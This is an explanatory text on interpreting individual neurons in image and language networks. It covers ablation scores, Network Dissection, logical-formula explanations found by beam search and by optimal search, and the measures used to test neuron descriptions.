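In the three-neuron example, the network works if C and at least one of A and B are intact. It works in three of the four coalitions with C intact and in none without C, so C's coefficient is 3/4. It works in two of the four coalitions with A intact and in one of the four without A, so A's coefficient is 1/4, and by symmetry so is B's.

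| Score | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 5/4 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |

The intercept b is −1/4. The fitted model correctly predicts 1 for the complete network, but when only C is intact, it predicts 1/2 instead of the true value, 0. No set of separate scores can express that C is useless on its own. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear model, but with different weights and constraints, which produce Shapley values.

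COAR uses only coalitions that are missing a small, fixed fraction of the components, so it avoids the half-ablated networks that dominate the Banzhaf value.

When every ablation removes the same share of neurons, keeping neuron i intact means ablating another in its place, so the regression can measure only how i compares with other neurons. Adding the same constant to every coefficient and lowering b to match leaves all the predictions for that share unchanged. In the three-neuron example with one neuron ablated at a time, scores of 0, 0 and 1 for A, B and C fit perfectly, but so do −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3. This doesn't change the ranking of components for a prediction, but it means that a negative coefficient does not by itself show that a component is harmful. Including some ablations of a different size would determine the constant.

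## Describing when a neuron fires with a logical formula

A filter's Shapley value doesn't show what the filter responds to. Ghorbani and Zou worked this out by looking at the photographs that activated a filter most strongly, which is practical for a few dozen filters but not for thousands. Compositional explanations automate this step. They build on Network Dissection, an earlier method that compares where in an image a neuron fires with where people have marked a concept.

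### Matching neurons to labels

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues first built a probing dataset, a set of labelled inputs for studying neurons rather than for training the network. Their dataset, Broden, merges five image collections and labels scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene labels, such as "dining room", cover the whole image.

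The method then tests each filter as a detector of every concept:

1. Run the network on all the images and record the filter's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the filter's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image's labels. The maps are much coarser than the images, so the method fills the gaps by bilinear interpolation, which takes weighted averages of neighbouring values.
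4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map exceeds the threshold. These pixels are the filter's mask.
5. Compare the mask with the pixels of each concept, and label the filter with the concept that matches best.

The measure of a match is intersection over union (IoU), added up over the whole dataset:

IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the concept) / (pixels in at least one of them).

The IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if there is no overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a filter as a detector of a concept if its IoU with that concept was above 0.04. This threshold is low, but they report that changing it affected how many detectors each network had without changing how the networks ranked.

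An example in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows why measures simpler than IoU fail. Suppose a neuron fires on pets, and the probing dataset has two pictures of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the measure is the share of the neuron's firing that a concept covers, "animal" gets a perfect score along with "pet". If it is the share of a concept's pictures on which the neuron fires, "dog" and "cat" get perfect scores too. The IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat". The paper tested whether the scores of 18 measures fell when a correct concept lost half its labels or gained extra ones. IoU was one of five that passed both tests.

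Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. For each filter of the image classifier AlexNet, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. For the filters in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden's colours and textures matched few of the patterns those filters detect.

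The same paper has some of the best evidence that single neurons are worth describing. The researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 filters of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotation loses no information, but the number of different concepts that matched a filter fell by 80%. If concepts lined up equally well with any direction in the layer, the rotation would have made no difference.

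### From labels to formulas

A single label is often too crude. A filter that fires on greenhouses, orchards and vegetable gardens gets only one of these names. Mu and Andreas kept Network Dissection's masks and IoU but replaced the label with a logical formula. Every labelled concept is a formula, and if L₁ and L₂ are formulas, so are L₁ OR L₂, L₁ AND L₂, and NOT L₁. Each formula is true of some pixels and false of the rest, so it has an IoU with the neuron's mask, just as a single concept does. The length of a formula is the number of concepts in it, and Network Dissection is the special case of length one.

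Trying every formula is impractical. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) count the formulas built by adding a different concept at each step with OR, AND or AND NOT. Counted this way, the 1,105 concepts that Mu and Andreas used give about 12 billion formulas with up to three concepts and about 5 × 10³⁴ with ten. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that an exhaustive search in that setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

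Mu and Andreas used beam search instead, which keeps only a short list of promising candidates:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten with the highest IoU.
2. Extend each of these ten with every concept, using each way of combining them.
3. Score the new formulas and again keep the best ten.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length, then return the one with the highest IoU.

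Each round scores about 33,000 formulas, so reaching length ten takes about 300,000.

The search can miss a good formula if its parts have low IoUs on their own. Suppose concepts A and B each cover 2,000 pixels and overlap on exactly the 100 pixels where the neuron fires. "A AND B" would have an IoU of 1, but A and B would have only 0.05 each. If ten other concepts have higher IoUs, the search drops both A and B after the first round and never tries the pair. A reviewer of the paper by Mu and Andreas raised this concern, and La Rosa and Gilpin have since developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula of a given length.

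### A worked example

Suppose a neuron fires on 100 pixels. The concept "water" covers 200 pixels, including 60 of those 100. Adding "river" to the formula covers 50 more pixels, and the neuron fires on 25 of them. Excluding blue pixels then removes 110 of the covered pixels, and the neuron fires on only five of these.

| Formula | Pixels covered | Overlap with the neuron | Pixels in either | IoU |
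|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 200 | 60 | 240 | 0.25 |
| water OR river | 250 | 85 | 265 | 0.32 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 140 | 80 | 160 | 0.50 |

The pixel counts are invented, but Mu and Andreas did find this formula for one of the filters they studied.

A pixel that the formula covers is a hit if the neuron fires there and a miss if it doesn't. Adding a concept with OR raises the IoU if the ratio of hits to misses among the newly covered pixels is higher than the current IoU. Adding "river" covers 25 more hits and 25 more misses, a ratio of 1, which is above the current IoU of 0.25. Excluding a concept with AND NOT raises the IoU if the ratio among the removed pixels is lower than the current IoU. Excluding "blue" removes 5 hits and 105 misses, a ratio of about 0.05, which is below the current IoU of 0.32.

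### What Mu and Andreas found in an image network

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" describes the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of its image network, a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 types of scene. The average IoU was 0.059 with single labels and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Longer formulas raised the IoU only slightly more.

The clearest example is filter 106, whose best single label is "bullring". At length three, its formula is "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court". At length ten, it adds five more sports venues and excludes football fields and railings. The filter evidently responds to sports grounds in general, so "bullring" was a misleading name. As the formula grows, its IoU rises from 0.049 to 0.121, 0.157 and finally 0.169 (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021, *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations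 of Units*).

Among the 128 filters that Mu and Andreas inspected by hand, using the length-ten formulas, the 88 they judged meaningful fell into three kinds:

| Kind | Filters | Example (up to three concepts) | What the filter detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction with related words | 50 | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field | Fields of plants |
| Abstraction with unrelated words | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape | Vertical rails |
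| Specialisation | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue | Water that isn't blue |

The other 40 were polysemantic. One of these, filter 21, fires on bookcases and fire stations, and its length-three formula is "bookcase OR fire station OR book".

A person still has to interpret the formulas for the 28 filters in the middle row. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" makes a filter look polysemantic, and nobody could get "vertical rails" from it without looking at the pictures. The boundary between the two groups also depends on who inspects the filters. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, repeated the exercise over a wider range of activations and warned that the judgement is subjective and the numbers are only indicative.

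Mu and Andreas report in an appendix how often neurons share a formula. With single labels, 15 filters were labelled "pool table", and only 42% of the labels belonged to just one filter. At length three, 97% of the formulas were unique, and at length ten all of them were. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that neurons are highly specialised, but it is weak evidence because there are so many possible formulas that even two very similar filters would rarely get the same one. For example, three filters have the formula "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two have "sink OR toilet OR countertop". These count as different concepts, although all five filters may well be detecting bathrooms and kitchens.

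### Neurons that fire on words

Mu and Andreas also studied a network for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. If the premise is "A dog is running on the beach", then "An animal is outside" follows from it, "The dog is asleep" contradicts it, and "The dog is chasing a ball" is neutral.

The researchers described neurons in the network's last hidden layer, using 10,000 pairs of sentences. Here a formula is true or false of a sentence pair instead of a pixel, and a neuron fires if its activation is above zero. The concepts are the 2,000 most common words and the parts of speech, each in the premise or the hypothesis. Four more concepts apply when the two sentences share more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their words.

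Neurons might respond to groups of words with similar meanings, so the formulas can also use an operator called NEIGHBORS. For example, NEIGHBORS(couch) is true if the sentence contains any of the five words closest to "couch" in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words with similar uses are close together. With this operator, the search doesn't have to add those words one at a time.

The table paraphrases some of the length-five formulas.

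| Neuron | Fires mainly when | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | the hypothesis contains "nobody" | 0.465 |
| 15 | the hypothesis contains "eating", "sitting", "sleeping" or "sits", and the premise doesn't contain "sits" | 0.239 |
| 133 | the hypothesis contains a neighbour of "couch", or a word like "indoors" or "home" | 0.202 |
| 870 | the premise contains "man" and the hypothesis doesn't | 0.123 |
| 99 | the sentences share more than 75% of their words | 0.118 |

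Most of these are shortcuts. In the sentence pairs used to train the network, "nobody" and "sleeping" are the words most strongly associated with contradiction, so a network can often guess correctly from the hypothesis alone. Similarly, high overlap between the two sentences is a clue that the hypothesis follows from the premise. Earlier research had shown that such networks rely on shortcuts like these, and the formulas show that individual neurons detect some of them. Mu and Andreas then compared the formulas with the network's accuracy and wrote misleading sentences.

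A high IoU doesn't guarantee a useful description. Neuron 473 has an IoU of 0.586, higher than any neuron in the table, yet Mu and Andreas mark it "unclear". Its formula requires a noun in the premise and excludes hypotheses with "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Nearly every premise contains a noun, so the formula is true of most pairs.

IoU depends on how often a neuron fires. A formula that is true of every input is uninformative, but its IoU equals the share of inputs on which the neuron fires, so it scores 0.58 for a neuron that fires on 58% of sentence pairs. Mu and Andreas kept only text neurons that fire on at least 5% of the pairs, whereas their image masks contain about 0.5% of the pixels. An IoU of 0.1 is therefore much harder to reach with a broad formula in the image network than in the text network, so scores from the two are not comparable.

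### What an IoU near 0.1 leaves unexplained

The image formulas have an average IoU of about 0.1. If a formula covers as many pixels as the neuron fires on, an IoU of 0.1 means that the two share 18% of each one's pixels. La Rosa and colleagues measured a similar overlap. Formulas of up to three concepts, with an average IoU of 0.08, covered 15% of the pixels in the neuron's mask, and the neuron fired on 18% of the pixels that the formula covered. Single labels covered 14% of the mask. A formula therefore typically misses most of the pixels where its neuron is most active.

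Mu and Andreas suggest three possible reasons: the activations may be noisy, the neuron may make mistakes, or it may detect something that has no label in Broden.

The threshold also limits IoU, because a neuron's mask contains about 0.5% of all pixels however many its concept covers. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, a neuron that fires only within it cannot have an IoU above 0.5/5 = 0.1. Scene labels make this worse because they cover the entire picture. A filter that fires only on the table in each dining room will match the label "dining room" poorly.

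A neuron can therefore detect a concept well and still have a low IoU with it. The aeroplane filter that Bau and colleagues found in VGG-16 in 2020 is good at identifying pictures that contain aeroplanes, but its IoU with "airplane" is only 0.09. A filter only has to respond somewhere in a picture to classify it, but its mask has to follow the aeroplane's outline to get a high IoU. An IoU of 0.1 could mean that the formula misses most of what the neuron does, or that the formula is right but the neuron's mask doesn't match the object's shape, and someone has to look at the images to find out which.

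Even a formula that matched the mask exactly would describe only the top 0.5% of activations. It would not tell us what the weaker activations respond to, and later layers receive those too.

### Why a long formula may fit without explaining

Makinwa and colleagues object that Mu and Andreas use IoU both to choose the formula and to grade it. The search keeps the shorter formulas as candidates, so its best score can't fall as the maximum length increases. Formulas of up to three concepts had a higher IoU than single labels for 99.8% of the 512 filters in a ResNet-18. This was almost guaranteed, so the increase in average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099 isn't by itself evidence that the longer descriptions are better.

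The rule about hits and misses explains why long lists joined by OR score so well. When the IoU is 0.05, adding a concept raises it if there is more than one hit for every 20 misses, so the neuron needs to fire on only about 5% of the new pixels. That is still nearly ten times its average rate, so the concept is usually related to the neuron. But the connection can be quite weak, and sometimes it may be a coincidence, since Broden has only 38 images on average for each type of scene.

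The appendix by Mu and Andreas lists 40 filters in order, without selecting the good ones, and includes several such cases:

| Filter | Researchers' own description | Best single label | Formula of up to three concepts | IoU at lengths 1, 3 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Red things | red | fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring | 0.045, 0.058, 0.069 |
| 36 | Complex white structures | boat | boat OR ship OR aircraft carrier | 0.041, 0.062, 0.082 |
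| 24 | Beds, fireplaces and other things | fireplace | fireplace OR buffet OR pulpit | 0.053, 0.058, 0.060 |
| 3 | Screens | auditorium | auditorium OR movie theater OR theater | 0.094, 0.177, 0.230 |

Filter 32 is the clearest failure. The single label "red" agrees with the researchers' own description, but the search replaces it with a list of places that often contain red things, which has a higher IoU but is a worse explanation. The length-ten formula for filter 36 adds lighthouses, cannons, workshops, piers, roller coasters, water towers and dams. It lists where the neuron fires, but a reader would have to guess what these things have in common. The extra seven concepts for filter 24 improve the IoU by just 0.002. Filter 3 gains a lot from a longer formula, though, and most of the places in it do have screens or stages.

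Some long formulas are also hard to read because the order of the steps matters. The length-ten formula for filter 8, which detects plants, contains "vegetable garden" twice. The search adds it early, later excludes "field", and then adds "vegetable garden" again to restore the parts of vegetable gardens that people had also labelled as fields. The repetition improves the match but doesn't help anyone understand the filter.

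The search also returns a formula even if the neuron has learned nothing. When La Rosa and colleagues ran their version on untrained networks, it mostly produced lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". A formula is therefore informative only if it fits better than a formula found for a random neuron would. Scoring it on images that the search hasn't used would also help, since coincidental matches should disappear there. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends this as a general rule, but Mu and Andreas don't describe doing it.

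Makinwa and colleagues propose grading formulas instead by detection accuracy, the share of images containing the concept in which the neuron fires somewhere on it. Detection accuracy generally falls as formulas get longer, and it favoured the single label for 56% of the filters in ResNet-18. But it doesn't count firing outside the formula, so "dog" would get a perfect score for the pets neuron. Its bias towards short formulas is therefore partly built in, as is IoU's bias towards long ones.

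A more direct test would be to ask people to predict where a neuron will fire, giving some the single label and others the formula. A reviewer of Mu and Andreas's paper listed the lack of user experiments as a weakness.

### No label, no explanation

Mu and Andreas emphasise that their method depends on labelled data, so a formula can't include a concept that nobody has labelled. Broden has no label for vertical rails, for example, so the search used cradles, buses and fire escapes, which happen to have them. Labels are expensive to collect, and the choice of what to label may itself be biased. Mu and Andreas therefore warn against concluding that a network lacks a certain kind of bias just because no formula shows it.

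Other models can now do some of the labelling. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation model, a network that marks which pixels belong to each of 1,825 concepts. They also raised the share of activations in the mask from 0.5% to 1%. The 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matched 51 types of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. But a segmentation model recognises only the concepts it was trained on, so people still have to label those first.

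La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, remove this restriction with segmentation models that accept any written description. The user types a list of concepts, the model marks them in the images, and the search for formulas runs as before. The search can find a concept such as "vertical rails" only if it is on the list, but the user can add concepts that the results suggest are missing and run the search again. On a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, the formulas for the strongest activations had an average IoU of 0.079 with the model's labels and 0.070 with human ones. These scores suggest that human labels are no longer essential. They don't show that the new formulas are more accurate, because each score treats its own labels as the truth, and the segmentation model can make mistakes.

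Even with better labels, two other limits that Mu and Andreas acknowledge would remain. A network may spread a concept over many neurons, and a formula that matches when a neuron fires does not prove a causal relationship.

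## Improving and testing the formulas

Mu and Andreas's 2020 search describes only a neuron's strongest activations, can miss the best formula, and needs hand-labelled images. Later researchers have worked on each of these weaknesses, and others have studied how to evaluate the descriptions.

### Describing weaker activations

The usual threshold discards 99.5% of a filter's activations. La Rosa and colleagues wanted to describe the rest as well, partly because preliminary experiments suggested that networks use several ranges of activation in their decisions. Their method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, has four steps:

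1. Collect all of a filter's non-zero activations on the probing dataset.
2. Divide them into five groups of similar values with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
3. For each group, mark the pixels where the activation lies between the group's lowest and highest values.
4. Search for the formula that best matches each of the five masks.

Each filter therefore gets five formulas. Using more than five groups mostly produced the same formulas again, with lower scores.

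The original search took over an hour per filter, so running it five times would be slow. The researchers sped it up by using the sizes and rough positions of the labelled regions to estimate the highest IoU each formula could have, then measuring the true IoU only if that estimate was high enough. This reduced the formulas measured per filter from about 40,000 to 129, and the time to under two minutes, without changing which formula the beam search returns.

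The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, with up to three concepts per formula.

| Range of activations | Average IoU | Filters with an uninformative formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The lowest range has the highest IoU but the least informative formulas. Most are lists of colours and common things, such as "black OR blue OR sky", much like the formulas the method produces for untrained networks. They score well because both the mask and the formula cover many pixels. If a mask covers a third of all pixels and an unrelated formula covers half of them, they will overlap on about a sixth of the pixels by chance. The IoU is then (1/6) / (2/3) = 0.25.

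These activations seem to be uninformative because they are close to zero. La Rosa and colleagues also studied a layer of DenseNet-161 that has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative. In that layer, formulas for the middle range of activations were uninformative for 95% of filters, compared with only 5% for the lowest range and 5% for the highest. Strongly negative activations may therefore be as meaningful as strongly positive ones, but the usual threshold excludes them.

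In the ResNet-18, higher activations often corresponded to more specific things. Filter 455 responded to streets in more specific settings as its activation rose. Weaker activations also tended to surround the object that the strongest ones marked. Other filters responded to unrelated things in different activation ranges. Filter 368, for example, responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks.

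La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 filters by hand and judged about 85% to be polysemantic across all five activation ranges. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they considered only the strongest activations. Some increase was inevitable, because a filter now needed five related formulas to count as having one meaning. But the increase is large enough to suggest that a formula for the top 0.5% of activations often describes the rest of a filter's activity poorly.

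### Finding the best formula

Beam search can drop a concept early even if it would have been useful in combination with another. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that discards a formula only if it cannot be the best one.

They start by separating pixels that have exactly one label (unique pixels) from those that have several (shared pixels). Covered pixels are again hits if the neuron fires there and misses if it doesn't. If the neuron fires on F pixels in total, then

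IoU = (unique hits + shared hits) / (F + unique misses + shared misses).

This is the ordinary IoU, but half of the counts are now easy to calculate. Two concepts never share a unique pixel, so joining them with OR adds their unique hits, AND leaves none, and AND NOT keeps those of the first concept. A computer can calculate the unique hits and misses of any formula from the counts for single concepts, without going back to the images.

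Shared hits depend on how much the concepts overlap, and the counts limit that overlap. Suppose a neuron fires on 50 shared pixels in an image, of which formula L covers 35 and concept k covers 20. Since 35 + 20 is 5 more than 50, L and k must overlap on at least 5 of these pixels, and they can't overlap on more than 20.

| New formula | Fewest possible shared hits | Most possible shared hits |
|---|---|---|
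| L OR k | 35 | 50 |
| L AND k | 5 | 20 |
| L AND NOT k | 15 | 30 |

The same reasoning limits the shared misses. The most hits and fewest misses give an upper bound on the new formula's IoU, and the fewest hits and most misses give a lower bound. La Rosa and Gilpin also calculate bounds for all the longer formulas that could be built from a formula, by assuming that the concepts added later will be as helpful, or as harmful, as any in the dataset could be.

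A candidate in their search is either a finished formula or the group of all longer formulas that begin in a certain way. The search then works like this:

1. Calculate both bounds for the candidates that begin with each single concept.
2. Find the highest lower bound, and discard every candidate whose upper bound is below it.
3. Take the remaining candidate with the highest upper bound. If it is a finished formula, measure its exact IoU. If it is a group, add one more concept in every possible way and calculate bounds for the results.
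4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no candidates remain, then return the formula with the highest measured IoU.

For example, if one formula is certain to have an IoU of at least 0.07, the search can discard all formulas beginning with "cat" once their upper bound falls to 0.06. To save time, it first calculates rough bounds from totals for the whole dataset, then calculates tighter ones image by image for only the most promising candidates. Measuring one formula exactly also tightens the bounds on others that begin the same way.

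The 1,198 concepts in La Rosa and Gilpin's version of Broden can form about 15 billion three-concept formulas. For an average filter in ResNet-18, the optimal search calculated bounds for about 128 million candidates and measured the exact IoU of only 47. This took 96 minutes, about as long as the original beam search, but a beam search that uses similar estimates takes about two minutes. Covering all 512 filters in the layer would take 34 days with the optimal search and less than a day with the faster beam search. The optimal search is much faster when labels never overlap, because all the counts are then exact. It took 91 seconds per filter with 847 non-overlapping concepts.

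La Rosa and Gilpin compared the best formulas with those from a beam search that kept five candidates per round:

| Network | Beam-search formulas that differ from the optimal one | Share of these with the same IoU anyway | Average IoU where they differ, beam search | Average IoU where they differ, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 17% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 2% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
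| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 27% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The gains are small and apply only to filters for which the two searches disagreed. Averaged over all the filters in ResNet-18, the improvement would be about 0.0004. Mu and Andreas kept ten candidates per round, so their search may have missed the best formula less often. Even the best formula of three concepts usually matches a filter's mask poorly, so beam search is not the reason IoUs are so low.

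A formula with a slightly higher IoU can have a different meaning. For one filter, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036. The best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040. The first formula includes sinks only if they are white, while the second includes sinks of any colour.

Formulas with equal IoUs can also differ in meaning. For another filter, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the filter ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but that is untested because the dataset contains flowers in dining rooms but no ball pits in them. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which covers the same pixels but excludes dining rooms only where there is evidence for it. This is a better description, although the guarantee concerns only IoU and so is no reason to prefer either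 formula. Anyone reading a formula with NOT in it should check whether the excluded combination occurs in the probing dataset.

"Optimal" also applies only to formulas built by adding one new concept at a time. The search cannot find a formula such as "(cat AND white) OR (dog AND black)", however well it fits. The search can become very slow for filters that match no concept clearly, and for data in which almost everything has several labels, such as the sentence pairs that Mu and Andreas used. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running beam search first and using the optimal search only on neurons that seem interpretable.

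### Replacing labels made by hand

In the open-vocabulary version, La Rosa and Gilpin let the user supply separate lists of concepts, such as one each for objects, parts and colours. The segmentation model then gives each pixel the most likely label from each list.

For the strongest activations of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, formulas based on the model's labels shared only 56% of their concepts with formulas based on human labels. For the second-lowest activation range, they shared 91%, but formulas for that range are often uninformative. Some disagreements are harmless, such as "CD player" in one formula and "video player" in the other. Others are errors, such as the model often labelling vertical tanks as arcade machines.

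Errors like this are hard to avoid because the model has to give every pixel a label from the list. If the right concept is missing, it assigns a wrong one, which can end up in a formula. If the list contains both "animal" and "cat", the model can give a cat only one of the two labels, although both are correct. Visual patterns are especially hard to label because these models mostly learn from phrases such as "a photo of a ...", which suit objects better. Adding "vertical rails" to the list may not be enough to find the filters that detect them.

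Adding missing concepts can improve a formula. One filter was labeled "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093, but seemed to respond to shops and shop windows. After La Rosa and Gilpin added these concepts, the new formula included some of them and had a higher IoU. They argue that adding concepts can't make a formula less faithful, because the search will leave out any that don't fit. But a larger choice of concepts, like a longer formula, can raise the IoU by coincidence, so the new formula should also be scored on other images.

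The open-vocabulary method is most useful when no existing labelled dataset suits the network. La Rosa and Gilpin studied a bird species classifier with 2,048 filters in its last convolutional layer. Using human labels from a dataset of everyday scenes, they got descriptions such as "pool table" (IoU 0.328) and "car" (IoU 0.22). These are very high scores for a filter's strongest activations. The filters may have fired on pool tables and cars in those pictures, but this reveals very little about how the network tells birds apart.

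They then had the segmentation model label features such as species, colours and body parts in bird photographs. In a study, 100 participants looked at regions that activated a filter and rated how many of a formula's concepts appeared in them (alignment) and how many were relevant to the network's task. Both ratings went from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

| Source of labels for the bird classifier | Alignment | Relevance |
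|---|---|---|
| People, on everyday scenes | 3.17 | 1.51 |
| Segmentation model with a fixed list of concepts, on birds | 3.83 | 2.59 |
| Open-vocabulary model, on birds | 3.32 | 4.30 |

The open-vocabulary formulas were by far the most relevant. The model with a fixed list did best on alignment, probably because it relied on the label "bird", which is hard for a non-expert to fault. That label is correct for almost any filter in a bird classifier, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

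### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Two simple measures separate these errors. Activation coverage is the share of the neuron's mask that the formula covers, and it is low if the formula is too narrow. Detection accuracy is the share of the formula's pixels on which the neuron fires, and it is low if the formula is too broad. (Makinwa and colleagues used the second name for a share of images, whereas La Rosa and colleagues calculate it from pixels.) For a single neuron, the two measures determine the IoU:

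1 / IoU = 1 / (activation coverage) + 1 / (detection accuracy) − 1.

They show why each step improved the formula in the earlier example of a neuron that fires on 100 pixels:

| Formula | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| water OR river | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Adding "river" mainly helps by covering more of the mask. Excluding "blue" loses a little of that coverage but makes the formula much more accurate.

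La Rosa and colleagues also tested descriptions by hiding everything in an image except the region the description covers and checking whether the neuron's activations stayed the same. The average similarity was 0.62 for single labels and 0.57 for formulas, where 1 means no change. The lower score is weak evidence against formulas because the test favours broad descriptions. Most of the single labels were for scenes, which cover the whole picture, so there was nothing outside them to hide.

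### Testing the measures themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests each measure by altering a correct description in two ways. The first test removes half of the description's labels at random, which makes it too narrow. The second adds random labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A measure passes if its score falls for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. The table gives the share of neurons whose score fell, averaged over several image and language models.

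| Measure | Half of the labels removed | Number of labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | 98.7% | 0% |
| Detection accuracy | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation between activations and labels | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Activation coverage cannot fall when a concept gains labels, because the concept still covers every part of the mask it covered before. This is a problem for one of the most common tests of neuron descriptions, in which people see the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and decide whether a description fits them. This test measures only activation coverage, so "animal" would pass for a neuron that fires only on pets. The raters in the original Network Dissection study did much the same, so their approval of a label doesn't show that it was specific enough.

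Many measures failed because most neurons fire rarely. If a neuron fires on 1% of inputs, a measure that counts every correct prediction equally, whether of firing or silence, gives nearly perfect scores to many wrong descriptions. Plain accuracy failed both tests for this reason.

Passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good measure, so the paper also used neurons whose function is already known, such as those in a classifier's final layer that each represent one class. It checked how consistently each measure ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81, detection accuracy 0.80 and activation coverage 0.67. Correlation probably did better than IoU because it uses the activations themselves, whereas IoU uses a threshold to reduce each activation to "fires" or "doesn't fire".

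Researchers who use language models to write descriptions often rely on correlation too. In a 2023 method by Bills and colleagues, a language model reads a description of a neuron and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This would be a good measure on randomly chosen text, but Bills and colleagues took half of the test inputs from those that activate the neuron most strongly. With this kind of sampling, correlation fell for only 60% of neurons when a concept had twice as many labels as it should, because the test has too few ordinary inputs to expose a description that is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests that this is why some descriptions that scored very high with that method did much worse when other researchers tested them with a measure that ranks descriptions exactly as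 IoU does.

### Testing free text with generated images

Free text has an obvious advantage over a formula, since it can mention things for which no dataset has labels. But this also makes it harder to test, because there may be no labelled images to compare it with. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, get around this by generating the images:

1. Give the description to an image generator and have it produce a set of pictures, for example 50.
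2. Run the network on these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs, and record the neuron's average activation on each.
3. Compare the two sets of activations.

The main score, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen control photograph. A useless description scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A second score is the difference between the neuron's average activations on the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of its activations on the control photographs.

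Kopf and colleagues first tested this method on output neurons with known classes. In four image classifiers, the correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.49. The method can therefore at least distinguish a correct description from a random one.

Kopf and colleagues then compared three ways of describing neurons near the end of a network. MILAN generates free text with a model that turns images into words. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to choose a description from the 20,000 most common English words and the dataset's labels. INVERT can build logical formulas, but the researchers limited it to a single concept. The table gives average AUCs for 50 neurons in each network.

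| Network and training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, scenes | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The free-text descriptions were barely better than chance. MILAN often produced phrases such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing". These are too vague to guide an image generator well, so some of the low scores may be due to the generator. "White areas" could correctly describe a neuron and still fail the test. INVERT had an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. On the second score, CLIP-Dissect scored higher than INVERT in all four convolutional networks.

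All the methods generally produced worse descriptions for earlier layers of ResNet-18. Those layers detect simpler patterns, which are harder to put into words.

This comparison didn't include any formulas with more than one concept, so it isn't evidence that formulas are better than free text. MILAN is also from 2022, and newer language models may write much better descriptions.

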